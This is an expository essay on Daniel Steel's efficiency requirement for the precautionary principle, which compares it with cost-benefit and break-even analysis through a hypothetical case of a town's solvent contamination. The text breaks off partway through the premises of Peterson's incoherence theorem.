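# Steel's Efficiency Requirement: Choosing the Less Costly Precaution Without Reliable Probabilities

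## The precautionary principle and choosing without probabilities

According to the precautionary principle, serious threats, usually to human health or the environment, can justify protective action before the science is settled. People often shorten it to "better safe than sorry". Much of its appeal comes from past failures, such as the asbestos case described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Regulators disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved the link, and by the time researchers did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

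The principle became a regular part of environmental treaties in the late 1980s. The legal scholar John Applegate (2002), in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, cites a survey by Arie Trouwborst that found references to it in fifty-three binding and forty-five non-binding international instruments. The wording varies a good deal, and only some versions address the cost of precautions.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher of science Daniel Steel argued that decision-makers should prefer the less costly precautions among those the principle can consistently recommend. He calls this requirement efficiency. But people mostly invoke the principle when they don't know how likely the harm is, and it is then much less clear what makes one precaution more efficient than another.

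### Cost in the Rio and Wingspread texts

The best-known statement of the principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." to protect the environment. Applegate regards this as the most authoritative version because so many states accept it and no other text seriously competes with it.

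In *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, the legal scholar Christopher Stone (2001) found the phrase "cost-effective" puzzling because he would have expected most backers of the principle to oppose it. Someone who wants to act early against an uncertain threat has little reason to give opponents a ground for refusing, especially cost, which is the objection they raise most often.

Stone offers a partial explanation in a note, citing the lawyer Peter Sand's account that the United States apparently added the word "cost" as an oral correction. But the phrase "cost-effective measures" was already in the corresponding principle of an earlier draft, the United Nations' *Rio de Janeiro Charter/Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). China and Pakistan submitted that draft on 19 March 1992, some eleven weeks before the Rio conference opened, on behalf of the Group of 77, the bloc of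 developing countries at the United Nations. The United States may have proposed the wording at some earlier stage, but the word can't have been a late insertion at Rio.

Applegate gives a more political answer. He argues that the United States and business interests pressed for weaker versions of the principle until they had reduced it "from a tiger to a housecat", and he counts the cost clause as part of that weakening. He writes that early conventions did not mention cost, whereas by 1992 such language was common. His evidence for this chronology is weak. His examples of agreements without a cost clause date from 1991 and 1992, so negotiators were producing texts with and without one at practically the same time.

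The Wingspread Statement is usually contrasted with Rio. In January 1998, thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and agreed on their own version of the principle, printed in full in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this version, when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The statement does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and has no cost clause.

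That omission is consistent with the participants' complaint that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis favor new products when their safety is in doubt. The participants wanted decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action, but they gave no rule for choosing among them. Someone who accepts the Wingspread Statement and believes that a threat is real therefore knows that a precaution is due but not which one to take.

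### Cost-effective or worth the cost

How puzzling the Rio phrase is depends on what it means, and Stone points out that the negotiators never explained it. It could refer to cost-effectiveness analysis, which identifies the cheapest way to reach a given goal. It could also refer to cost-benefit analysis, which tests whether a measure's expected benefits exceed its expected costs, with both expressed in one unit, normally money, and so leaves the goal itself open to question.

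Suppose a town finds traces of an industrial solvent in its wells, and nobody is sure whether the solvent harms people at that concentration. The council decides to remove 90% of it. A treatment plant would do this for $4 million, and piping in cleaner water from the next valley would do it for $2.5 million. On a cost-effectiveness analysis, the council should build the pipe, and it can decide this without any view on how dangerous the solvent is.

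A cost-benefit analyst would ask whether the town should act at all. Suppose the solvent, if harmful, will cause $20 million worth of illness, all of which the pipe would prevent. If the probability that it is harmful is 10 per cent, the expected benefit is 0.10 × $20 million, or $2 million. That is less than the pipe costs, so the council should take no precaution. At a probability of 20 per cent, the expected benefit is $4 million and the pipe is worth building. Whether to act therefore depends on the probability, but the pipe ranks above the plant at any probability because it is $1.5 million cheaper.

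If "cost-effective" in Principle 15 has the narrower sense, supporters of precaution give up very little by accepting it, since they get the same protection and have money left over for other threats. If it means "worth the cost", the clause brings back the calculation that the Wingspread participants distrusted, and Applegate's complaint about taming is a serious one. Some support for the narrower sense comes from the United Nations climate convention, which came out of the same round of negotiations. Under its Article 3.3, policies should be cost-effective "so as to ensure global benefits at the lowest possible cost", which suggests choosing the least costly way to achieve a given benefit. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the article doesn't specify a level of benefit, and Stone considers the meaning of the Rio phrase unsettled.

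### What it means not to know the odds

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses decision theory's standard names for three conditions of knowledge. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes of their choices and can assign a probability to each. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but have only partial or imprecise probabilities, or none. Under *ignorance*, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

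Stone's example of risk is a $200,000 house on a hillside where fires sometimes break out. Experience tables for the area, which account for factors such as the distance to brush and to the nearest fire station, put the expected loss at $200 a year. If every fire destroyed the whole house, that would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of fire each year. An owner who dislikes risk might pay $250 a year to eliminate it. Within that budget, she looks for the cheapest mixture of smoke detectors, fire-retardant materials and insurance. Both kinds of analysis fit together here because she can use the probability to estimate how much safety is worth buying before she compares prices.

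The Encyclopedia illustrates uncertainty with a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and the authorities can add iron acetate to it or do nothing. Some scientists believe that the treatment will save the lake, others that the lake will recover without it, and others that the lake will die either way. The treatment would also do some harm to land animals that drink the water. All the possible outcomes are known, but nobody knows how likely the treatment is to help.

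New technologies can also bring ignorance. Stone's main example was genetically modified organisms. People worried partly that these might do a kind of harm nobody had yet imagined, and nobody can assign a probability to an outcome they haven't thought of.

In practice, experts can nearly always give a probability, but it may have little basis. This can happen in several ways.

The most obvious reason is the lack of a record. Insurers can draw on many past hillside fires, but a new organism or chemical has no comparable history. Sometimes nobody can produce the missing evidence by experiment either. Controlled experiments on people would show how toxic a substance is, but societies forbid them, and Stone notes that no test could reveal with high confidence what happens when greenhouse gases reach two or four times their pre-industrial level.

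A good model can replace a record if scientists agree on one. Stone describes a case where they don't. Warming might melt glaciers, so that the planet reflects less sunlight and warms faster, or it might produce clouds that cool the planet again. A scientist may be able to state well-defined probabilities for either path, but has no basis for dividing the probability between them. Estimates of climate damage had a similar weakness when Working Group III of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviewed them for the Third Assessment Report in 2001. The group had low confidence in the functions that turn warming into damage, because they combine errors about nature with errors about society, and because researchers had a poor understanding of how people would adapt.

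Stone writes that for some novel dangers, experts cannot reach consensus on data, theory, outcomes or probabilities, or even on the best and worst cases. A regulator who uses one expert's figure is then in effect choosing which expert to trust.

Stone considers it as arbitrary to treat every possibility as equally likely as to assume the worst. The resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. With one bad path and one good path, the bad path gets a probability of one half. If someone then divides the bad path into two variants, the bad outcomes together get two thirds, although nobody has learned anything about the climate.

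Stone adds that scientists can still learn something about warming from geological data and computer simulations. In most real cases, which lie between the hillside house and complete ignorance, people have some evidence of how likely the harm is, but not enough to support a probability that all informed people would accept.

### The dilemma objection

The precautionary principle is meant for uncertainty of this kind, but its critics doubt that it is useful there. Steel calls their main argument the dilemma objection. On a weak reading, the principle is that uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of serious threats. This is true but trivial, because no reasonable person ever demanded complete certainty before taking a precaution. On a strong reading, the principle requires precaution against every serious hazard that is scientifically plausible. But precautions have hazards too,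 so the principle will often forbid the measures it requires.

Stone's article illustrates problems with both weak and strong readings of the precautionary principle. The weak reading rules out waiting for full scientific certainty, but he observes that practically no one proposes to do that in the disputes over climate change, deforestation and modified crops. People disagree about how much to do, given what they know about the science and the costs, and Principle 15 does not help them decide. As an example of a strong reading, he cites the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982. It says that activities whose potential adverse effects are not fully understood "shall not proceed". The effects of an activity are never fully understood, so anyone who took the Charter literally would do nothing.

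The strong precautionary principle can rule out even doing nothing. Stone gives the example of using microbes to clean up an oil spill. The microbes might escape and do damage, so the principle gives a reason not to release them. But the untreated oil also threatens the environment, which under the same principle is a reason to act. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the principle, thinks people overlook such contradictions because they focus on one threat at a time.

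Defenders have mostly tried to rescue the strong reading. Applegate argues that critics attack a caricature, because none of the texts commands regulators simply to ban whatever is in doubt, and a precaution can be a field test, a limited period of approval or further research. He is right about the Rio and Wingspread texts, but the "shall not proceed" in the World Charter for Nature is such a command. Steel replies that the objection does not depend on bans, because any precaution raises it if the side effects are bad enough to trigger the principle again.

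Other defenders would add a minimum standard of evidence to exclude far-fetched fears, but the contradiction returns if the evidence for the side effects also meets that standard. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests instead that each use of the principle has a context in which one danger is salient. For example, giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is not considered in that context. Steel finds no justification for deciding in a context that leaves out a plausible and significant harm. His objection seems right, since a hospital setting its policy on antibiotics ought to consider resistance.

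Steel looks for the answer in proportionality, the idea that the strictness of a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He thinks earlier writers left this idea too vague, and he tries to make it exact with several requirements, including efficiency. Some requirement of this kind seems necessary, because defenders who insist that the principle can recommend measures between a ban and no action need a way to choose among them.

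The choice for the town's wells was easy because the pipe and the plant removed the same amount of solvent. It would be harder if the $4 million plant removed nearly all of the solvent and the $2.5 million pipe only half. A cost-benefit analyst would multiply the illness that each prevents by the probability that the solvent is harmful, but nobody has a reliable probability. A cost-effectiveness analyst would ask what level of protection the council has settled on, but the council may still be arguing about that. The cost estimates may also be unreliable, since Stone warns that where the benefits of control are obscure, the costs usually are too. It is therefore unclear how anyone can call one precaution more efficient than another without knowing how likely the harm is.

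## Steel's view that cost decides among consistent precautions

In Steel's account, a decision-maker considers cost last. She first decides which harm to guard against and how much evidence is enough to act on. She then rules out any precaution that the same standard would forbid, and compares the costs of those that remain. None of these steps requires a numerical probability, so she can follow them even when nobody knows how likely the harm is. The choice is less clear when two precautions give different amounts of protection, because it depends on how one reads the efficiency requirement.

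### The parts of the principle

Steel builds the precautionary principle out of three parts. The most basic is the Meta-Precautionary Principle, the rule that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. He calls it "meta" because it restricts which decision rules may be used and does not itself select a policy. For example, a regulator deciding whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water should avoid any rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyze, but she cannot choose among the three limits using this principle alone.

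This sounds like the weak reading that critics dismiss as trivial, but Steel replies that some respectable rules fail the test. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Neil Manson explains that the Meta-Precautionary Principle is meant to exclude relying on cost-benefit analysis alone. Steel describes that method as allowing a precaution only "if it can be shown" that the expected benefits outweigh the expected costs. Without the probabilities, nobody can show this, so the precaution is not allowed and the hazard remains. A cost-benefit analyst may answer that a rough estimate is enough, but some people do insist on proof, so a principle that rules out their position is not trivial.

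The second part, which Steel calls the tripod, is a template with three blanks. The harm condition specifies the kind of damage that matters, the knowledge condition specifies how good the evidence of it must be, and the last blank is the recommended precaution. Steel calls each way of filling them in a version of the principle. One version would ban an activity if it is merely possible that the activity leads to irreversible harm. Another would replace the activity with an alternative, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that it will lead to such harm.

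The philosopher Thomas Boyer (2019), in his *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes a version of the precautionary principle that Steel favors. Under this version, an activity should be "phased out or significantly restricted" if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to a catastrophe. But Steel does not treat this version as the only correct one. Boyer notes that Steel neither sets one standard of evidence for every case nor treats catastrophe as the only harm that counts.

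With so much freedom to fill in the blanks, people could justify almost anything. The third part, proportionality, is meant to prevent this, and Steel divides it into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that "among those precautions that can be consistently recommended, the less costly should be preferred".

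Steel uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of what consistency excludes. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend a preemptive war in those circumstances, then the principle cannot justify that war. He states this as a conditional, but one could argue that the condition is met. A war could itself plausibly cause mass death, so a version strict enough to demand action against a suspected weapons program would probably forbid the invasion too.

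In *Precaution, bioethics and normative justification*, the philosopher Christian Munthe (2015) explains that Steel includes efficiency to meet a different objection, that the precautionary principle has to prescribe unacceptable additional risks or lost opportunities. A precaution can pass the consistency test and still waste a great deal of money.

Steel also explains how to choose a version of the precautionary principle (p. 30 of his book, as cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The decision-maker selects a safety target and defines the harm condition as a failure to meet it. She then selects the least stringent knowledge condition that still gives a version she can apply consistently. This means she acts on the weakest evidence she can without equally weak evidence also counting against the precautions.

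### Climate change and the carbon tax

Steel uses climate change to show that the consistency test does not rule out every precaution. Manson reports Steel's argument that the possible effects "can reasonably be characterized as catastrophic" because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. There is clearly a plausible mechanism, so the version of the precautionary principle that Boyer quotes calls for restricting the activities that cause warming.

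The consistency test also applies to the restrictions themselves, such as a carbon tax, which is a charge on carbon dioxide emissions. Steel cites an estimate that an effective carbon tax would reduce world gross domestic product by 1% to 3.5% by 2050, and he finds little basis for calling this an economic catastrophe. The version that recommends the tax therefore does not also forbid it.

If the estimate means that the world economy in 2050 would be 3.5% smaller with the tax than without it, then with growth of 2% a year, the world would reach the same income a little under two years later. This loss would be large but hardly catastrophic. Steel also does not need to know where in the range the true cost lies, because the conclusion is the same at both ends.

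The estimate could be badly wrong, and someone can always describe a chain of events in which the tax sets off a financial collapse. If a bare possibility of harm were enough to trigger the principle, it would recommend both adopting and rejecting the tax. Raising the knowledge condition to require a scientifically plausible mechanism removes this contradiction, unless opponents can supply such a mechanism for the collapse. Climate change easily meets the higher standard.

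Manson's main objection to this argument is that Steel never makes the idea of catastrophe clear. He accepts that most people would call the climate harms catastrophic and the cost of the tax not catastrophic. But two easy examples do not define a health catastrophe or an economic catastrophe, or show how to compare the two.

This objection also matters for efficiency, because a precaution's cost can count in two ways. A cost high enough to meet the harm condition disqualifies the precaution, while a lower cost only affects its rank among the alternatives. A tax that cost 3.5% of world output would be ranked, and one that cost half of world output would presumably be disqualified. Whether a tax that cost 15% would be disqualified depends on the concept that Manson finds unclear.

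The climate argument shows only that a carbon tax is permissible. To apply the efficiency requirement, a government would have to compare the tax with other consistent measures, such as rules requiring power stations to install particular equipment. If these would cut emissions as much as the tax but cost more, the government should choose the tax.

### A solvent with two routes into the water

In a hypothetical case, a factory in a small town uses an industrial solvent. Toxicologists know of a plausible way it could damage the liver, but they can't tell whether it does so at the concentrations that might reach the town's drinking water.

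If the solvent is dangerous, it will poison the water by one of two routes. The common route is through the factory's wastewater, which enters the river upstream of the town. The rare route is through the ground beneath the factory, where the solvent could seep into the town's wells. Geologists understand how this would happen but have seen it at very few sites. The three possibilities are therefore poisoning by the common route, poisoning by the rare route and no poisoning. Poisoning by either route would do $300 million in harm, and nobody has reliable probabilities for any of the three possibilities.

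The town council can do nothing, at no cost. It can have a filter fitted to the wastewater pipe for $4 million, which would block the common route but not the rare one. It can also block both routes, either by having the factory switch to a substitute solvent for $10 million or by closing the factory for $60 million. However, the factory's waste heat is the town hospital's only source of heating.

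The table adds the cost of each option to any harm from the solvent that the option fails to prevent, in millions of dollars.

| Option | Cost | Loss if the common route is real | Loss if the rare route is real | Loss if there is no poisoning | Passes consistency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 | Not a precaution |
| Filter | 4 | 4 | 304 | 4 | Yes |
| Substitute | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
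| Closure | 60 | 60, plus harm to patients | 60, plus harm to patients | 60, plus harm to patients | No |

Suppose the council's safety target is that nobody in the town should suffer serious damage to their health. The harm condition is then any serious damage of this kind, and the council has to decide how much evidence of it to require. If bare possibility is enough, the council must act against the solvent, but it must also reject the substitute, since any chemical might conceivably turn out to be poisonous. So the council raises the standard to a scientifically plausible mechanism. The solvent meets it. The substitute does not, assuming that toxicologists have tested it properly and found nothing. (If nobody had studied the substitute, it would pass just as easily, which is a weakness in the test.)

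The council could raise the standard further and require proof that the solvent is harmful. That standard would also be consistent, but the proof might not arrive until people fell ill. Steel says to use the least stringent condition that works, so the council would require only a plausible mechanism.

Next, the council checks its precautions against this version. Closing the factory would leave hospital patients without heat in winter, which could seriously damage their health through an obvious mechanism. This version therefore recommends both for and against closure, so the council rules closure out. The filter and the substitute do no comparable damage, so they remain options.

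If the hospital installed its own boiler, closing the factory would become consistent, but it would still cost $50 million more than the substitute and block the same two routes. The order of the steps matters more if closure is cheap. If closure cost only $5 million and the hospital had no boiler of its own, a council that compared only costs would choose closure as the least expensive way to block both routes. A council following Steel would reject it as inconsistent before comparing costs.

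The council has not needed a probability at any point. It applies the same knowledge condition, a yes-or-no test of the evidence, to the solvent and to the side effects of each precaution. In the last step, it compares prices. Steel intended the method to work without probabilities. In the abstract of a lecture, *Robust Decision Making and the Dilemma Objection to the Precautionary Principle* (2011), he treated the idea that people may act without firmly established numerical estimates of the probability of harm as a core theme of the principle.

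The council can decide whether a mechanism is plausible without being able to say whether the chance of harm is 1% or 20%, even if plausibility involves some rough sense of likelihood. A critic might say that it does, because calling a mechanism plausible means that it is not too unlikely. The Encyclopedia reports an answer from David Resnik, another defender of precaution, who bases plausibility on things like coherence, explanatory power and analogy with known cases. On his view, a threat can be plausible even if people think it will almost certainly never happen, though not everyone will accept such a sharp separation between plausibility and probability.

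Steel's procedure allows the use of probabilities where they exist. Boyer reports that Steel defines scientific uncertainty as the lack of a model whose predictions for the task at hand are empirically well confirmed, which is a matter of degree. Manson points out that the principle can therefore apply even where people have probabilities. This suits the many real cases that lie between known odds and complete ignorance.

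Costs are often harder to compare than the table suggests. In the same lecture abstract, Steel rejects the assumption that everything of value fits on one numerical scale, and this applies to costs as much as benefits. Suppose a third way of blocking both routes cost only $8 million but drained a wetland. It would cost less money than the substitute but do more harm to wildlife, so the council would have to judge how much the wetland matters before it could call either option less costly. The efficiency requirement is quick to apply only when one precaution is less costly in every respect or when all the costs are of one kind.

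Costs can also be uncertain. If the substitute might cost $3 million or $30 million, the council can't tell whether it is cheaper than a $10 million alternative. The council may want probabilities for that comparison, even though it did not need them to decide that the solvent was a threat.

### The limit against delay

Comparing costs can become an excuse for doing nothing. The factory's owner might ask the council to wait two years while engineers find out whether the substitute would cost $10 million. The owner can point out that the study is much cheaper than either the substitute or the filter. But some doubt will remain when the study is finished, and the owner can then make the same argument for another one.

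Steel rules this out with the Meta-Precautionary Principle, under which people should not compare the efficiency of policies in a way that turns scientific uncertainty into "grounds for continual delay". The council can therefore choose the cheapest precaution it knows about, using the cost estimates it has, without proving that no cheaper one exists.

The word "continual" allows some research, and Manson lists further study of a technology among the precautions a version can recommend. Steel's sentence gives no test for when study becomes delay. A sensible council might agree to one study with a fixed end date, if the result could change its choice, and install the filter in the meantime. The filter would add to the total bill if the council later chose the substitute, but the town would not spend two years exposed to the common route.

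Steel worries more about delay than haste because of how governments have acted in the past. In his fourth chapter, as Boyer summarizes it, he argues that governments have often responded to serious environmental problems late and at great eventual cost, but have rarely rushed into seriously harmful regulation. If that is right, a rule that makes it easy to wait will usually worsen their tendency to delay.

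Boyer accepts the argument but thinks it applies to fewer cases than Steel claims. The record concerns public policy on health and the environment, and it supports acting against catastrophes with a plausible mechanism. Steel also applies the principle to preemptive war and to an individual's decision to ride a motorcycle without a helmet, and a history of slow environmental regulation is weak evidence about either. The solvent is clearly the kind of case the record covers, except that the harm to one town may be too small to count as a catastrophe.

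Manson worries that Steel overcorrects. Steel wants caution to influence how scientists assess evidence, which rules governments adopt and how regulators apply them, and Manson thinks this counts the same harm two or three times. His example is genetically modified crops, but toxicology also illustrates the problem. According to the Encyclopedia, toxicologists usually take a level of exposure that was acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by 100 to get an acceptable level for people. If a council treats any exposure above that level as a plausible threat, and acts on plausible threats without waiting for more evidence, it adds a second margin of safety to the first and may spend more on precaution than it intended. Each margin may be reasonable, but a council that wants to keep costs down should at least know how many it is using.

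### What the cheaper precaution has to achieve

The council still has to choose between the filter and the substitute, which are both consistent. The filter is $6 million cheaper, so it seems to be the efficient choice, but it leaves the rare route open. Whether the council may choose it depends on which precautions Steel means to compare.

On what can be called the cheapest-measure reading, efficiency compares all consistent precautions, however much protection they give. This is the more literal reading of the sentence on page 10, which mentions only consistency and cost. Efficiency then favors the filter, but the problem is that it would favor a cheaper measure even if that measure barely helped. For example, the council could print leaflets about the solvent for $10,000. These would do no harm and hardly any good, but efficiency would prefer them to the filter.

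On the other, fixed-target reading, the decision-maker compares the costs only of precautions that reach the chosen level of protection. If the remedy must block both plausible routes, the filter is ruled out and the council should choose the substitute, the cheapest consistent precaution that blocks both. The council should choose the filter if the remedy only has to block the common route, because the filter costs less. On this reading, efficiency amounts to cost-effectiveness analysis with consistency as an extra test.

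The wording of Steel's preferred version gives some support to the cheapest-measure reading. It requires people to phase out an activity or restrict it significantly, and a filter on the wastewater pipe could well count as a significant restriction even though one route stays open. Leaflets would not count, so the wording excludes token measures, but it sets no definite level of protection.

The instructions on page 30 support the opposite reading, and they are better evidence because they describe how to construct a version. The decision-maker starts from a safety target and defines harm as a failure to meet it. With the filter in place, there would still be a plausible mechanism by which people in the town could be poisoned. The harm and knowledge conditions would therefore still hold, and the version would still call for a precaution, so the filter can hardly be the precaution it requires.

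The purpose of efficiency also supports the fixed-target reading. Steel introduces efficiency as part of proportionality, which is supposed to fit the precaution to the threat. If a council always chose the cheapest harmless measure, it would respond to a deadly solvent the same way it responds to a mildly irritating one. Steel therefore probably intends the fixed-target reading, although the sentence on page 10 would be clearer if it made this explicit.

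This reading makes the choice of target very important. The council's target was that nobody should suffer serious damage to their health, and its knowledge condition required a plausible mechanism. The rare route has such a mechanism, so the council must block it even though geologists have seldom seen it happen. If the rare route had been merely conceivable, the filter would have been enough.

Boyer mentions a theorem in the book's appendix on the uniqueness of suitable versions, but warns that applying Steel's proposal requires value judgments. Choosing the safety target is one of them. Munthe likewise objects that efficiency only ranks the precautions that a version recommends and doesn't help in choosing the version.

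A council member who thinks the rare route is very unlikely will want to know why the town should spend another $6 million to block it. Under Steel's procedure, the reason is that the filter would not meet the target. She may reply that the target is too strict, and that nobody can sensibly decide how strict to make it without some idea of how likely the rare route is.

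## The cost-benefit view that efficiency needs probabilities

The council member who objects to spending another $6 million on the rare route is reasoning like a cost-benefit analyst. On this view, knowing which precaution is less costly is of little use until someone has weighted the protection each one gives by the probability that the town will need it. If the chance of poisoning by the rare route is 1 in 10, the filter leaves an expected loss of $30 million, and choosing it to save $6 million would be foolish. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only $30,000, and nearly all the extra money spent on the substitute is wasted. Steel's procedure leads to the same choice in both cases, because the rare route has a plausible mechanism either way.

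The philosopher Charlotte Werndl defended cost-benefit analysis against Steel in a 2016 review of his book. Sunstein had already made much of the case for it.

### Risks on both sides of a precaution

Before Steel's book, Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, objected to strong versions of the precautionary principle because every option carries risks. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Testing a new drug for a long time protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without a treatment they need.

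Steel's consistency test answers part of this criticism, since it makes the council look for harm that the precaution itself might cause. But a precaution can only pass or fail the test. Suppose toxicologists discovered a plausible way for the substitute to damage the liver too, but nearly all of them thought this much less likely than poisoning by the original solvent. The council's version of the principle would then rule out the substitute, just as it rules out closing the factory. The council could demand stronger evidence of harm, but the rare route might not meet the new standard either. A cost-benefit analyst with even a rough idea of the two probabilities could say that the switch makes the town safer.

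Sunstein also argued that the cost of a regulation can endanger health, because richer people tend to be healthier. The estimates he cites range from one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost to one for every $50 million, and one of the most careful studies puts the figure at $15 million. He admits that the link is disputed. If it is real, a regulation costing $200 million could lead to between 4 and nearly 30 deaths, so the council can't wait to consider cost until it has dealt with safety.

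His example of arsenic in drinking water is harder for Steel. Lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost the United States over $200 million a year. It might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as six, at roughly $2 million to $33 million per life. A stricter limit costs more and protects more, so telling a regulator to find the cheapest way to reach her target doesn't help her choose the limit. Cost-benefit analysis is meant to help with that choice, but here its result depends on an estimate of lives saved that varies by a factor of more than sixteen.

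Sunstein suspects that people who ignore likelihood often do so because a bad outcome is vivid. He calls this probability neglect. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, people took far more precautions than the odds warranted, and some, such as extra driving, very probably increased their risk. A council that had just read about a poisoned town might make the same mistake with the rare route.

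### How cost-benefit analysis differs from Steel's requirement

Cost-benefit analysis can reject every precaution, as it did for the town's wells when the solvent had only a 10% chance of being harmful. Under Steel's account, a plausible mechanism for serious harm is enough to require some precaution.

Cost-benefit analysis also needs a single unit for harms and costs. An analyst has to compare liver damage with dollars, whereas Steel's council has to compare the prices of two precautions. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) explains how American agencies assign a dollar value to deaths. If people will pay at most $90 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, then 100,000 such payments add up to $9 million, which the agencies call the value of a statistical life.

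Sunstein concedes that this method has limits. If wheelchair users would pay $200 a year for independent access to public bathrooms, that figure may be a poor measure of how much the access improves their lives. He still defends putting a price on such things, because a government deciding whether to require access will spend some amount on it anyway, and is more likely to spend sensibly if it has compared that amount with others. This is a good reason to write the numbers down, though they may still be inaccurate.

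Finally, cost-benefit analysis lets a large gain outweigh a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose the factory could use no other solvent and its production was worth $50 million to the town. If the chance of poisoning was 2%, the expected harm would be $6 million, so the analyst would let production continue. Steel's preferred version of the precautionary principle would still require the town to restrict production if the poisoning counted as a catastrophe. The size of the gain would matter only if losing it would itself be a catastrophe.

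### Break-even probabilities

None of this helps a council that has no probabilities. The usual answer from supporters of cost-benefit analysis is to work out how likely the harm would have to be for the precaution to pay for itself, and then ask whether it is at least that likely. The calculation takes one line:

break-even probability = extra cost ÷ harm averted

The extra cost is the difference in price between two options. The harm averted is the damage that only the more expensive option would prevent if the threat were real. The substitute costs $6 million more than the filter and would avert $300 million of harm from the rare route, so it is worth the extra cost if the rare route has a probability above 2%. If the substitute cost $200 million, the extra cost would be $196 million and the break-even probability would be about 65%.

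The second figure counts strongly against Steel's procedure. Geologists have seen the rare route at very few sites, and hardly anyone would think it more likely than not that this town's wells were about to become another. Yet on the fixed-target reading, the council would have to buy the $200 million substitute if nothing cheaper blocked both routes, unless the expense itself seriously damaged people's health.

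The council also has to include doing nothing among the options it compares. Suppose the common route has a probability of 1% and the rare route 2.1%. Because the rare route is above the 2% line, the substitute has a lower total expected cost than the filter, $10 million against $10.3 million. But doing nothing has an expected cost of only $9.3 million, so a council that compared just the two precautions would wrongly choose the substitute.

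Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's instructions to US federal agencies, recommends this kind of analysis, which it calls "threshold" or "break-even" analysis, when benefits that agencies cannot quantify are likely to be important. As Sunstein quotes it, agencies should ask how small those benefits could be before the rule would yield no net benefit. Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, so he knew the practice well.

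He gives the example of a regulation that costs $5 billion and might prevent a $1 trillion financial crisis. The regulation breaks even if it lowers the probability of the crisis by half a percentage point. In a real case, the Department of Justice concluded that its rule against rape in prisons would pay for itself if it prevented 1,671 of an estimated 260,000 rapes a year, which is less than 1%.

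The same division can also start from what a government spends and give the probability it seems to be assuming. In a lecture reported by the magazine Reason, the judge Richard Posner put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, valuing each life at $7 million and adding $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack. Dividing the spending by the loss gives 1 in 500,000. If the research would prevent the attack entirely, the spending is worthwhile when the yearly probability is above that figure. If it would only halve the chance of an attack, the probability has to be above 1 in 250,000.

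The break-even probability also depends heavily on the value given to the harm. Without the allowance for pain and suffering, the loss in Posner's calculation would be $700 trillion and the break-even probability 1 in 350,000. In the town example, valuing the poisoning at $100 million would raise the break-even probability from 2% to 6%, and valuing it at $1 billion would lower it to 0.6%. Anyone who rejects the value given to liver damage can therefore reject the resulting break-even probability too.

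The council then has to judge whether the true probability is above or below the break-even point. Sunstein says that break-even analysis works best when there is a lower or upper bound. If geologists had studied 1,000 similar sites and found this kind of seepage at five, the council could reasonably treat 0.5% as a rough upper bound, since the solvent might be harmless even if it seeped. It would then choose the filter over the substitute without needing an exact probability. Sunstein criticizes the Justice Department for leaving out this step. It calculated how many rapes its rule had to prevent but didn't explain why it expected the rule to prevent that many.

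The way an agency presents the result can also mislead people. The Justice Department found that the costs and benefits of one rule on wheelchair-accessible toilets would balance if users valued the improvement at about $2.20 per visit, which sounds like very little. Sunstein points out that an employee might make 600 visits a year, so even at $2 a visit the cost comes to $1,200 a year.

He admits that the method can't settle the matter when an agency has no bounds and no comparable cases. An agency that goes ahead anyway is "opting for precaution, relying on a hunch, or stating the conclusion". He still thinks the calculation is useful because it shows which assumption the decision depends on, so people can check it as evidence comes in. The legal scholar Richard Revesz also welcomes the calculation in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014), unless it draws effort away from measuring the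 benefits properly.

Break-even analysis therefore weakens Steel's complaint that cost-benefit analysis allows a precaution only if someone can show that it is worth the cost. A council can use the 2% threshold without proving anything about the rare route. But if informed people's estimates of the probability range from 0.1% to 10%, the council needs another rule for what to do in the meantime. If that rule is to wait until someone shows that the probability is above 2%, Steel's complaint applies again.

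### Peterson's incoherence theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson went further than Sunstein. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes, because every version conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. He proved two theorems. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, concentrates on the second, which he considers the more powerful. (This is Thomas Boyer-Kassem, who reviewed Steel's book under the name Boyer.)

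Peterson assumes that people can rank outcomes by how likely and how desirable they are, without giving either a number. "Fatal" simply marks outcomes bad enough to fall below some cut-off. The theorem has four premises:

- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other act, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
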